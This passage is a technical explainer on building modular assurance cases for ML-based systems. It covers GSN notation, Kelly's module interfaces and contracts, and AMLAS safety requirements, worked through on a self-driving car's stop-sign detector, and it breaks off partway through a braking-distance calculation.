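# Modular assurance cases for systems with machine learning components

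## What an assurance case is and what machine learning changes

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated context. Engineers write one to persuade others, usually an independent assessor or a regulator, that the system is fit for a particular use and setting. A good case also lets readers see where the argument might fail. An assurance case is called a safety case when its top claim concerns safety, and a security case when it concerns security. Safety cases have long been used in industries where a failure can kill. Their use for systems with machine learning (ML) components is more recent and less settled. An ML component is a part whose behaviour comes from data, together with the software needed to run it.

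### The parts of a case and how to draw them

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brakes stop the car within 80 metres". Evidence is material that bears on the claim, such as a test report, an analysis or an inspection record. The argument is the connected series of claims that leads from the evidence up to the top claim. Without it, a reader must guess why the evidence matters. Context specifies what a claim covers, such as which car and which roads. An assumption is a statement that the author openly takes as true without supporting it. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 defines such terms and a top-level structure for an assurance case, but according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), it prescribes no notation and sets no requirements on the quality of the content.

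Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its current rules appear in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021); the SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company. A small argument about a car's brakes needs only four elements:

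- A rectangle, which GSN calls a goal, holds the claim: "The brakes bring the car to rest within 80 metres from its maximum permitted speed."
- A box with rounded ends holds the context: "Paved public roads, wet or dry."
- An oval with the letter A holds an assumption: "The tyres have at least the legal minimum tread."
- A circle, which GSN calls a solution, points to the evidence: "Track test report."

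A line with a solid arrowhead runs from the goal to the circle and means "supported by". Lines with hollow arrowheads run from the goal to the context and the assumption and mean "in context of". With the solid arrow, the author asserts that the track report is sufficient to establish the claim. If the report shows that every test took place on dry asphalt, the argument has a fault, because the context includes wet roads. The diagram makes such a fault easier for a reviewer to find, but it does not prove the claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that GSN only documents an asserted argument.

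Larger arguments break a goal into smaller goals. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains the step ("argue over each hazard in turn"), and an oval with the letter J gives a justification for a step or a claim. A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, whereas a justification applies only to that element. This difference matters when several teams share an argument, because an assumption near the top applies to the work of people who may never have read it.

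Engineers also reuse arguments as patterns, which have blanks for the details of a particular system. GSN shows these blanks in curly brackets. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes a pattern whose top goal is that an ML component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in a defined environment. An engineer fills in the name of a component, such as "the object detection component", and attaches the documents that describe the actual system and its surroundings. Other symbols show where a branch repeats, for example once per requirement, and where the engineer must choose between alternatives. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but an argument that was sound for one system can look just as convincing for another where its premises are false. Under the GSN standard, each pattern should therefore come with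 a written description of its purpose, when it applies and what work remains after an engineer fills in the blanks.

### Where regulators have asked for safety cases

Nuclear power was the first British industry to adopt safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces the requirement to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 and its licensing scheme. Railway operators came under the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations in 1994, as privatisation divided the network among many companies. A new issue of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard extended the requirement to defence suppliers in 1996. In aviation, air traffic services and UK military aircraft need safety cases, but civil aircraft are certified without them, and the industry has an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues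 found no empirical evidence that safety cases outperform other approaches to safety.

Assurance cases appeal to regulators because they are flexible. Prescriptive rules require a company to show that it has met a list of technical requirements. Under goal-based rules, the regulator sets a goal and the company must argue that its own design meets it. This suits technologies such as self-driving vehicles, for which nobody yet knows the right list of requirements. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for automated driving. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that manufacturers must submit a documented safety case that the driving system presents no unreasonable risk, with a "competent and careful human driver" as the benchmark. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits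 Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

### What changes when a component learns

For conventional software, engineers write down what each part must do, and a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design to the code and the tests. They can't do this for a component that recognises stop signs, because a single high-definition video frame is an array of more than six million numbers, and nobody knows how to write a rule that picks out the arrays that contain a stop sign.

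Supervised learning replaces the rule with examples. Developers assemble a training set of *n* pairs,

*T* = (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ),

in which each *xᵢ* is an image and each *yᵢ* is its label. They suppose that some unknown function *f* generated the labels, so that *y* = *f*(*x*), and training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*. A loss function measures how far the outputs of *h* lie from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters of *h* to reduce that distance. A low loss on *T* is only a means to an end, because *h* has to work on images outside *T*. The name for this property is generalisation.

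The images and labels therefore serve as much of the detailed specification. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe data as an encoding of the requirements that developers want the model to embody, and conclude that any assurance argument has to consider data explicitly. There are still written requirements, but they mostly concern results, such as how often the detector may miss a sign, while the examples define what a sign looks like. If no training image shows a stop sign half hidden by a branch, the specification has a gap that a reader of the requirements document will not notice.

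Claims about the component also become statistical. A trained model with fixed parameters ordinarily gives the same output for the same image, so the uncertainty lies in which images it will receive. Testing the detector on ten thousand frames gives an estimate of how often it errs on similar frames, and that estimate applies on the road only to the extent that road conditions resemble the test. An engineer can often fix hand-written code by finding and correcting the faulty line, but a detector that misses signs in fog has no such line. Its developers will probably add foggy images to the training data and retrain it, which may also change how it behaves in sunshine.

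Retraining produces a new model. Training is partly random, and Paterson and colleagues point out that each resulting model is distinct, even when many satisfy the same safety requirements. Test results therefore apply only to the model that engineers tested. After retraining, the old results describe a component no longer in the car, but other parts of the assurance case, such as the analysis of what happens when a vehicle runs a stop sign, may not need to change.

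### A stop-sign detector and its vehicle

Paterson and colleagues develop their method on a self-driving vehicle that must obey stop signs. Information passes through the vehicle in this order:

1. A video camera supplies a stream of frames.
2. Image pre-processing evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes each frame.
3. The object detector, an ML component, draws a box around each object in the frame and then gives each box a label, such as "car" or "stop sign".
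4. The object database combines these results with information from other sensors, tracks each object and estimates its position and path. Its capacity is finite, so it merges some objects and discards others.
5. Decision software chooses an action on the basis of the database.
6. The brakes carry out the action, along with the accelerator and steering where necessary.

The detector can fail in several ways. If it misses a stop sign, the vehicle may enter a junction at speed. It may mistake a stop sign for a give-way sign. It may also recognise a sign but misjudge its location. On a motorway, for example, the car could stop abruptly on the main carriageway because of a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the next exit. The car could also stop abruptly if the detector mistakes a tree or an advertising board for a stop sign, and another vehicle could then hit it from behind.

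These errors harm no one until a vehicle acts on them. The detector outputs only boxes and labels, and whether a wrong label matters depends on the rest of the system. Suppose a detector misses the sign in one frame out of twenty. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in just under six seconds, and a camera running at ten frames per second supplies almost sixty frames. If the decision software needs only a handful of detections, scattered misses will do little harm. At 100 kilometres per hour, the camera supplies fewer than thirty frames over the same distance, while the braking distance is roughly four times as long, so the same detector may be too unreliable. The surroundings also matter. Misses in fog are unlikely to be scattered evenly, because fog that hides a sign in one frame will usually hide it in the next.

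The claim "the detector is safe" is therefore incomplete, and no amount of testing could support it. Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety from performance and reliability because a safety claim has meaning only in relation to the system, the component's role in it, the environment and the hazards present. An engineer can argue instead that the detector meets the safety requirements for its use in this vehicle, within a stated operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions in which designers intend the system to work, such as road types, weather and light.

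### The lifecycle of a learned component

Ashmore and colleagues divide the life of a model into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, with monitoring and updating as parts of deployment. AMLAS, the six-stage method of Paterson and colleagues, adds scoping and requirements before these four. Counting operation and change as separate stages brings the total to eight.

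| Stage | What engineers do | The stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements fall on the component | The duty to stop at signs leads to a requirement to detect them in time |
| Requirements | Turn the safety requirements into measurable properties of a model | A threshold for accuracy, and the range of rain, fog and glare over which it must hold |
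| Data | Collect and label examples, and fill gaps with altered or synthetic ones | Road images with a box and a label for each sign |
| Training | Produce candidate models and select one | A choice among detectors that balance missed signs and false alarms differently |
| Verification | Check the finished model on data kept from its developers | Hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
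| Deployment | Install the model on its real hardware, connect it and test the result | The detector runs on the vehicle's own computer with its own camera |
| Operation | Watch for failures and for conditions outside the agreed scope | A monitor detects fog thicker than the tests covered |
| Change | Update a part and renew the evidence that the update affects | The developers retrain the detector on images of a new sign |

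Developers don't always move through the stages in the neat order that a table suggests. When a model fails verification, they return to training or collect more data, and they may repeat this many times. The vocabulary can also mislead people who move between professions. ML developers use "validation" for the frequent checks of a model during training. In software engineering, as Ashmore and colleagues point out, it means an independent assessment of whether a system satisfies its users' needs. A safety assessor who reads "validated model" in a developer's report could assume that the model has received far more scrutiny than it has.

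### Size and change

A complete case for the vehicle must cover every link from the camera to the brakes, and each link calls for different expertise. Specialists in image labelling seldom know much about brake wear, and a brake engineer cannot easily judge whether a training set contains enough fog. Length adds to the difficulty. Sujan and colleagues found that safety reports for petrochemical sites often run to several hundred pages and take considerable staff time to produce. No single team can fully understand a case of this size, yet its top claim depends on the parts fitting together, and a fault may lie between two parts that their own teams consider sound. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* includes guidance for systems made up of several systems, each with its own safety case. Under this guidance, authors should document the interactions, for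 example by arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration.

GSN similarly lets authors divide a case into argument modules, which are self-contained parts with declared interfaces, and connect them through "away goals" and "contracts". Each team can then maintain the part it understands, while other teams rely on a short list of that part's claims and dependencies.

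Updating a model creates a separate difficulty. If the case is one continuous argument, retraining a detector puts all of it in doubt, because nobody can easily tell which claims depended on the old model. The team can rebuild the whole case, which is expensive, or change the version number and hope the argument still holds. Teams will face this choice repeatedly, since Paterson and colleagues expect ML-based systems to be updated more often than conventional ones and apply their deployment stage to every update as well as to the first release. If the case records which lifecycle stage produced each piece of evidence, the team that retrains the detector can go straight to the training and verification results it has to replace, then check whether the claims the rest of the vehicle relies on are still true.

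## Dividing the argument into modules

A team can retrain a detector without revising the rest of the vehicle's safety case only if everyone agreed beforehand what the rest of the case relies on from the detector's part. *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) sets out a way to reach and record such agreements, and extends GSN to express them. Kelly wrote for integrated modular avionics, in which several programs share a set of computers on an aircraft and engineers can add, move or replace one program without redesigning the others. Manufacturers traditionally wrote a safety case for a single fixed configuration. Bate and Kelly argue in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* that this practice removes the flexibility, because every new configuration needs a new case.

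Teams using Kelly's method choose the boundaries between modules, write an interface for each module, join modules whose interfaces match, and record each join in a contract. They also test the structure against changes they expect, preferably before they have written much of the argument.

### Vertical and horizontal cuts

Kelly describes a safety case as consisting of objectives, argument, evidence and context. A module contains the same four elements for one aspect of the case. Authors can separate it from other modules in two directions.

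In a vertical cut, the claims of one module are the objectives of another. For example, the argument for a whole vehicle needs the claim that the detector meets its safety requirements. The vehicle's module states this claim without supporting it. The detector's module has the same claim as its top goal and supports it with data and tests.

In a horizontal cut, one module supplies context that another assumes. Kelly's example is the claim that engineers have identified all of a system's hazards. An argument that they have dealt with every identified hazard depends on this claim but doesn't include it as a step.

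Mistakes across a horizontal cut are harder to spot. If the detector's module fails to support its claim, the vehicle's argument has a visible gap. But if the hazard analysts forget the stop signs that school crossing wardens hold up, the mitigation argument still looks complete, because every hazard on the list has a mitigation.

### Choosing the boundaries

Kelly borrowed four rules from software design. Each module should cover one coherent set of objectives and depend on other modules as little as possible. Module boundaries should follow the division of labour and the commercial contracts between organisations. The structure should leave places to attach later additions, and it should separate arguments that will probably change from those that probably won't. The rules can conflict, and the case for the stop-sign vehicle could reasonably be divided in at least four ways.

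Dividing the argument by component gives the camera, the detector and the decision software a module each. Kelly prefers this for avionics as far as possible, because engineers who replace a part can then replace its module. However, some properties belong to no single component. *Assurance Case Guidance* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) gives end-to-end timing as an example. Engineers can give each component a time budget, but the sum tends to be pessimistic because the components will seldom all be at their slowest on the same frame. If the camera, detector, object database and decision software may each take up to 100 milliseconds, the budgets add up to 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 5.6 metres. Testing the whole chain would give a more realistic figure, but engineers would have to repeat the test whenever any of the four components changed.

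Dividing the argument by lifecycle stage produces modules for requirements, data, training and verification. This works well for evidence about procedures. For example, if one company labels images for three ML components in the same way, a single argument about labelling can serve all three. The SCSC guidance recommends considering such overarching process arguments. The drawback is that retraining one model affects the data, training and verification modules together.

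If the argument is divided by supplier, each company knows exactly which claims it must support. The SCSC guidance gives the example of a system whose three elements come from three suppliers. Each supplier argues that its element meets the security requirements allocated to it, and the system's argument includes the explicit assumption that the elements can be treated independently. This division works only if the design keeps the suppliers' software separate. Supplier boundaries also change for commercial reasons. If the vehicle maker takes over image labelling from a contractor, for example, the case needs new module boundaries even though nothing in the car has changed.

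Dividing the argument by hazard probably makes it easiest for a regulator to read, since each module deals with one danger, such as running a stop sign or braking without cause. But the same detector can miss signs, report signs that aren't there, and get a sign's location wrong. Each module would therefore cite the same test reports, and retraining the detector would mean reviewing every module again.

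The detector will probably change more often than anything else in this vehicle, which favours a cut by component at the outer level. Inside the detector's module, a further cut by lifecycle stage keeps the requirements apart from the results that retraining replaces. The top-level module can still argue hazard by hazard. Kelly's own examples all come from avionics; the following division applies his rules to the vehicle. Below the top-level module are six others, each with one main claim:

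- **Hazard identification:** the list of hazards at stop signs is complete.
- **Detector:** the detector meets its allocated safety requirements throughout the ODD.
- **Camera, with image pre-processing:** every frame sent to the detector stays within stated limits for brightness, noise and resolution.
- **Decision software, with the object database:** the software commands a stop in time whenever the detector reports a sign as its requirements demand.
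- **Computing platform:** the vehicle's computer runs each program correctly and within its time limit.
- **Non-interference:** no program can corrupt another program's memory or take its processor time.

The top-level module also needs a claim that the brakes carry out the command. Until somebody writes a module to support that claim, it stays in the diagram as an undeveloped goal.

Non-interference needs its own module because the other arguments depend on it but can't establish it. Kelly separates intended interactions, such as the detector sending labels to the object database, from unintended ones, such as the navigation screen taking processor time from the detector. An unintended effect can also travel along an intended connection, as when a faulty unit floods a shared data bus with messages. Kelly recommends arguing about unintended effects once, from properties of the platform such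 as memory protection, so that the argument holds for whichever programs run on it. He also separates the content of a message from its delivery. The detector's module covers whether the detector chose the right label, and the platform's module covers corruption of the label on its way to the database.

According to the SCSC guidance, defining a rigorous interface between modules takes considerable effort, especially where the case must give high assurance. The effort is worthwhile around parts that change often, but an interface between two parts that carry little risk and seldom change has little value.

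### The module interface

An interface lists what a module offers and what it needs. Kelly requires seven items, and the table fills them in for the detector.

| Interface item | Entry for the detector's module | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals addressed | The detector meets its allocated safety requirements throughout the ODD | Guarantee |
| 2. Evidence presented | Report on the training data; test report on the verification data; report of tests on the vehicle's own computer | Must agree with other modules |
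| 3. Context defined | Model version; frame format; definition of a correct detection; assumption that signs follow the national design | Must agree with other modules |
| 4. Goals that still need support | Every frame that reaches the detector stays within stated limits for brightness, noise and resolution | Rely |
| 5. Goals that a named module supports | The computer runs the detector correctly and in time (computing platform); no other program can disturb the detector (non-interference) | Rely |
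| 6. Evidence held in a named module | Timing measurements (computing platform) | Rely |
| 7. Context held in a named module | Allocated safety requirements and ODD (top level); list of hazards at stop signs (hazard identification) | Rely |

The camera appears in row 4, among the goals with no named supporting module. The vehicle maker may buy cameras from several companies over the years, so the detector's argument specifies what any camera must deliver without naming the module that will show that it does.

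The last column comes from rely-guarantee reasoning, a technique for specifying programs that run alongside one another, which Kelly takes from work by the computer scientist Cliff Jones in 1983. A rely condition is what a program may assume about interference from its surroundings. A guarantee is what the program achieves if the rely conditions hold. Write *R* for everything in rows 4 to 7 and *G* for the goal in row 1. The detector's module then argues:

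If *R* holds, then *G* holds.

Once other modules have established every part of *R*, the author of the whole case can assert *G* unconditionally. If any part of *R* is false, for example because the camera sends frames darker than the limit, the module gives no reason to believe *G*, however good the detector's test results are. The analogy with programming is limited, because a programmer can sometimes prove that a program meets its guarantee, whereas the step from *R* to *G* in an assurance case rests on evidence and judgement. A reviewer may find the interface clear and still reject the argument behind it. *R* and *G* can also be stated numerically, as a component contract, and the numbers then need an argument to justify them.

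The evidence and context in rows 2 and 3 must not contradict those of any other module. For this reason Kelly makes the interface a "grey box", in which authors may keep intermediate goals private but must list all evidence and context, including assumptions made deep inside the argument. For example, the assumption about sign design might appear only beside a claim about labelling, but a team that wants to sell the car in another country still needs to see it. Reusing a component without exposing its assumptions can have severe effects, and Kelly cites the Ariane 5 rocket as an example.

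Kelly also advises authors to word the claims they need from other modules as ends instead of means. "Every frame stays within the limits for brightness" leaves a camera maker free to choose a solution, while "the camera has an automatic iris" prescribes one. Authors should state the least they can accept, since a supporting module can always do better than a limit but may fail to reach a target that is stricter than necessary. They should also avoid making context narrower than the argument requires. In Kelly's example, the context of one module is a working temperature of 10 to 20 °C and that of another is 20 to 30 °C, so the contexts clash when the modules are combined.

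### Joining the modules

Where authors already know which module supports a claim, they cite the claim with an away goal, a rectangle that repeats the claim and names the supporting module in its lower part. The current GSN standard requires the repetition to be exact. It also doesn't allow the claim to be broken down further in the citing module, because that breakdown belongs in the named module.

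An away goal can support a claim directly or provide the backing for a line of reasoning. The strategy for the detector is to judge it from tests run on it alone. The away goal "no other program can disturb the detector", which refers to the non-interference module, backs that strategy. Without it, the test results would apply only to a detector that has the computer to itself. Under Version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard, whoever draws an away goal also asserts that its context is consistent with the context of the claim it supports.

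To join two modules, such as the detector's and the camera's, Kelly prescribes three steps:

1. Match the goals. Compare what each module still needs with what the other offers, in both directions.
2. Check that the evidence and context of the two modules are consistent.
3. Follow every reference from one module to the other and confirm that the cited item exists.

A module may match a goal only partially, because one goal may need support from several modules. To join three or more modules, authors combine two and then add the rest one at a time. The order doesn't affect the result. Two modules may also support each other without circular reasoning, as long as the claims belong to separate lines of argument.

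The first and third steps are largely clerical. Kelly admits that the consistency check is easy to state but hard to carry out. One module may list the ways each part can fail, while another contains a fault tree, which works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to cause it. The two may describe the same system differently. An analysis may also rely on an unstated assumption that two parts fail independently, when a model elsewhere in the case shows a connection between them.

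The stop-sign vehicle could easily have this last fault. The decision software's developers may calculate the chance of missing a sign as if each missed frame were independent of the one before, while the detector's test report may show that fog hides a sign for a second at a time. The combined argument would then be unsound, even though the wording of the goals matches exactly. The SCSC guidance also mentions simpler mismatches in units of measurement, byte order and reference points. It requires assumptions to be compatible, not identical, and the combination must still cover the scope that the whole case claims. For example, a camera module that covers temperatures from −30 to 50 °C can serve a vehicle with an ODD of −10 to 40 °C.

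Once two modules pass these steps, an inter-module contract records the result. Kelly's form has sections for the participating modules, the matched goals, the context and evidence judged to be consistent across the modules, and the resolved references. For the detector and the camera, it might contain the following.

| Section of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participants | Detector module; camera module |
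| Goal that the detector needs | Every frame that reaches the detector stays within stated limits for brightness, noise and resolution |
| Goal that the camera offers | The camera and pre-processing deliver frames within those limits throughout the ODD |
| Context held to be consistent | Issue 3 of the ODD; the same definition of light, moderate and thick fog |
| Evidence held to be consistent | Camera test report; detector test report on the verification data |
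| Resolved references | Frame format, which the detector's module defines and the camera's module cites |

An engineer who later wants to revise a module can read the contract to see what must remain true. Software developers use contracts between components for much the same purpose. Bates, Bate and colleagues explain in *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems* that contracts reduce the cost of maintaining and upgrading software because developers who rework a component know the constraints on it.

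Sometimes one module offers a claim in a form that another cannot use. Kelly describes a military safety case that calls for software at a certain "safety integrity level", while the supplier's evidence shows a "development assurance level" under the civil aviation rules. He inserts a third module, an abstraction layer, between the two. This layer breaks both claims down into detailed requirements on matters such as testing and coding standards, and then relates the two sets. The top module does not refer to the civil scheme, and the translation may be reusable in later cases.

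The detector's supplier and the vehicle maker could face a similar mismatch. The supplier may report how often the detector misses a sign in a single frame, but the argument for the decision software depends on how often the vehicle fails to register a sign during a whole approach. An intermediate module can link the two rates. It can't simply multiply the single-frame probabilities, because misses cluster in fog and so aren't independent.

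Besides the component modules, the case needs separate modules for how components combine and interact. Kelly rejects the belief that modular cases ignore the behaviour of the whole system, but he doesn't expect the component arguments to cover it on their own. In the vehicle's case, one interaction module might address a detector and a braking system that each meet their requirements but together make the car brake and release repeatedly as a distant sign goes in and out of view.

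### Trying the structure on expected changes

Kelly adapts a test from the Software Architecture Analysis Method, which Kazman and colleagues developed to judge whether a software design will be easy to modify. The people writing the assurance case list all the credible changes that could affect it during its life and note which modules each change would disturb. A change is local if it affects one module, non-local if it affects several, and architectural if it forces revisions to a large share of the structure.

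For a proposed avionics case of fourteen modules, Kelly finds that modifying an application affects only one module, provided that the application's interface stays the same. Adding an application requires one new module and revisions to two existing ones. These counts come from inspecting the structure on paper, so they indicate how much revision a good division into modules could avoid but don't measure savings on a real project.

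*Retraining the detector.* The designers of this structure want retraining to be a local change. The developers produce a new model, and the detector module's authors replace the version number, the data report and the test results. If the new evidence still supports the goal in row 1 of the interface and the module requires nothing more from neighbouring modules, the other modules do not change.

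The walk-through shows two ways the change can affect other modules. First, a larger network may run more slowly and break the time limit in the platform's module. That dependence is in the interface, so the people maintaining the case will notice it. Second, the new model may miss no more frames than the old one but miss them in longer runs, which could stop the decision software from tracking a sign. This dependence is not in the interface. If the allocated requirements limit only the average miss rate, the detector still meets them and the contract appears to hold. This can be fixed by publishing a second goal in row 1, a limit on consecutive misses, and recording it in the contract with the decision software. Retraining is then a local change as long as the new model meets both goals, and any failure to meet them is visible.

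Replacing the camera requires a new camera module and a new check of its contract with the detector. The new frames may stay within every stated limit and still differ in colour or noise pattern. The detector was trained and tested on the old camera's images, so its module needs new evidence even though the model is unchanged. The platform's module may also need revision if the new camera sends more data. The change is non-local, and no choice of module boundaries could have made it local, because the detector depends on the camera through its input data as well as through any written limit. If the detector's module can support its published goals again, the change stops there, and the decision software and the hazard list are unaffected.

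*Merging the detector and the planner.* Suppose the developers replace the detector and the decision software with a single network that takes frames and produces steering and braking commands. This removes the boxes and labels, along with the claim that stop signs are detected. That claim was the top goal of the detector's module, and the decision software's module relied on it. The top-level argument must also change, because it allocated requirements to two components that are no longer separate. The hazard analysis needs revision too, since "the detector misses a sign" is no longer an observable event inside the system. The camera and platform modules may keep most of their contents, but they need new contracts. This architectural change is comparable to Kelly's example of a new memory system that allows applications to interfere with one another in new ways. He accepts that a change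 to something so fundamental will spread widely.

Developers who expect to merge the two components within a year or so could instead start with one module covering everything between the camera and the brakes. The module's top goal would stay the same after the merger, but until then, each retraining of the detector would require them to revisit a much larger argument. The test shows this trade-off, but the choice depends on an estimate of which changes will come and how often.

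Another warning is when two unrelated changes affect the same module. By Kelly's reasoning, the module may cover too much. For example, a new style of stop sign and a new processor would both require revisions to the detector's module, because it contains results from images and results from the vehicle's computer. The tests on the vehicle's computer could go in a smaller module inside it.

### Additions to the notation since 2001

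Version 3 of GSN, from May 2021, gives Kelly's ideas standard symbols and rules. An "architecture view" shows only the modules and the links between them, so a reader can see the structure before reading any module. A small mark on a claim makes it public, which allows other modules to cite it. Modules can contain other modules, which the proposed division of the detector's argument requires. The contract can remain a table or become a contract module, which contains a GSN argument that the goals offered by some modules satisfy the goal needed by another. A contract module can also include an argument that the modules' contexts agree. The detector and camera might need a contract module if the camera maker measured brightness with test charts in a laboratory and somebody has to argue that the limits also hold on the road.

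The standard's default interface has six items instead of Kelly's seven. It adds the module's identity and configuration, which is useful when a detector exists in several trained versions, and it attaches the relevant context to each public goal. However, it includes only public evidence, while Kelly wanted all evidence listed. The consistency check can therefore miss an assumption that appears only in an unpublished test report.

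Authors may also publish several interfaces for one module, each showing a different amount of it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a summary of the changes in Version 3, gives protecting intellectual property as a reason. A detector supplier could show its full interface to an independent assessor and a shorter one to the vehicle maker. The standard requires even the shorter version to include the context for every goal it offers. This protects the vehicle maker from the worst surprises, but the maker still can't compare the evidence behind the goals.

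The SCSC guidance also warns that cross-references between reports can undo the benefits of a modular case. If each module has its own report and every report cites the current issue of all the others, revising one report means reissuing the whole set. The guidance suggests removing these cross-references and listing the current issue of every report in a single index. Retraining the detector then changes only the detector's report and the index.

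Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and their colleagues have given arguments of this kind a mathematical basis. *Hierarchical Safety Cases* extends GSN so that readers can view a case at different levels of detail. In *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney, Pai and Whiteside address the difficulty of understanding and managing arguments that combine hazard analyses, tests and formal proofs for a whole system. Precise definitions let software automate work that people would otherwise do by hand. Denney (2022), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, describes AdvoCATE, a NASA tool that builds on such foundations. It can fill in argument patterns, fold and unfold levels of detail, answer queries about a case and verify the structure of arguments, and its developers have used it in real projects with unmanned aircraft. This work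 supports the claim that software can reliably process the structure of large arguments. It doesn't show whether a given division into modules will contain a change, or whether the test data represent the road. A hierarchy also solves a somewhat different problem from Kelly's. Folding away the detector's argument makes the diagram easier to read, but it doesn't show the camera team which of the detector's claims they can rely on.

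Tool support for modular arguments is uneven. In August 2021 the SCSC guidance found that very few tools fully supported modularity. The notation has stayed stable since then, and *OntoGSN*, the machine-readable vocabulary of GSN that Bueno Momčilović published in 2025 and revised in January 2026, still takes Version 3 as its source. Tool makers have therefore not had to keep up with a changing standard, but some tools still lack the features that matter most for dividing up work. According to *Standard support*, part of the documentation for the diagramming program gsn2x, the program implements the modular extension only in part and supports neither module interfaces nor inter-module contracts. Adelard claims in *Goal structuring notation* that its commercial tool ASCE fully supports Version 3, and its *Modular GSN Extension* lists elements including public goals, away goals and references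 to contracts. Since this is the vendor's own account, a buyer should try ASCE on a small case with at least one contract and one restricted interface.

A team whose tool lacks these features can still follow the method, since Kelly's interfaces and contracts are tables that fit in an ordinary document. The team loses automatic checks, such as finding an away goal that refers to a deleted claim. Even with those checks, engineers from the camera and detector teams have to compare their test reports to establish that both sets of tests covered the same kinds of fog.

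## Setting the requirements for the learned component

The main claim of the detector's module is that the detector meets its allocated safety requirements throughout the ODD. If those requirements are too weak, the vehicle can still run a stop sign even when the detector passes every test. Engineers therefore have to justify the requirements before they argue that a model meets them.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) provides a procedure for both. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson and colleagues later applied it to the stop-sign detector. AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning that finishes before release, and it starts from the hazard analysis of the whole system.

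| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated safety requirements | ML safety requirements; results of validating them |
| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Data requirements; development, internal test and verification data |
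| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Model; log of development decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Verification results |
| 6. Model deployment | Model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Deployment assumptions log; integration test results |

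At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a GSN argument pattern with the documents they produced. The six completed patterns form the component's safety case. A failure in verification may show that a requirement was wrong, in which case the team returns to stage 2.

The method takes a lot of work even for a simple system. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of it to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They restricted its ODD to country roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic, but still had to produce 34 items, from requirements to data sets, and a large safety case.

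### Stage 1: from the hazard to the detector

In Stage 1, engineers decide which safety requirements the component must meet, and then fill in the first argument pattern. The requirements at this stage mention no ML technology or metric. They describe what any object detector in this position would have to do, however its developers built it.

The allocation depends on what else could prevent an accident. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to take account of redundant components and human oversight, either of which may allow a less strict requirement for the detector. In SMIRK's hazard analysis, for example, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, but braking for a "ghost" as barely controllable because the driver cannot counteract it. A self-driving vehicle has no driver to respond when the detector misses a stop sign, so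 its detector must meet a stricter requirement.

Someone also has to decide how many missed signs are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues list existing systems, safety standards and the views of experts and users as sources for such a limit. Paterson and colleagues suggest comparing the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver, which gives a permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs on those miles gives a limit per sign. For illustration, if the vehicle meets 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one every 10,000 miles, the limit is one missed sign in 5,000.

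For the detector, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector correctly detects and locates a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** In each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists is below 1%.
- **SR3:** The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

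They correspond to the hazards of a missed sign, a false alarm and a misplaced sign.

In the argument pattern for this stage, these requirements are part of the context of the top goal, and the strategy splits the argument into development and deployment. The pattern also includes the assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements, which AMLAS does not support. In a modular case, that support belongs in the top-level module, which is already listed in the detector's interface as holding the allocated requirements.

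### Checking SR1 and SR2 with arithmetic

Paterson and colleagues name the factors behind SR1, including frame rate, speed and worst-case braking, but put no figures on them. The figures below are illustrative. A car travels at *v* = 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), brakes at *a* = 3 m/s² and takes *t* = 0.5 seconds to react to a detection. Its stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 10 + 66.7 ≈ 77 metres.

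That leaves just over 3 of the 80 metres, which the car covers in a sixth of a second. A camera at 30 frames per second captures five frames in that time.

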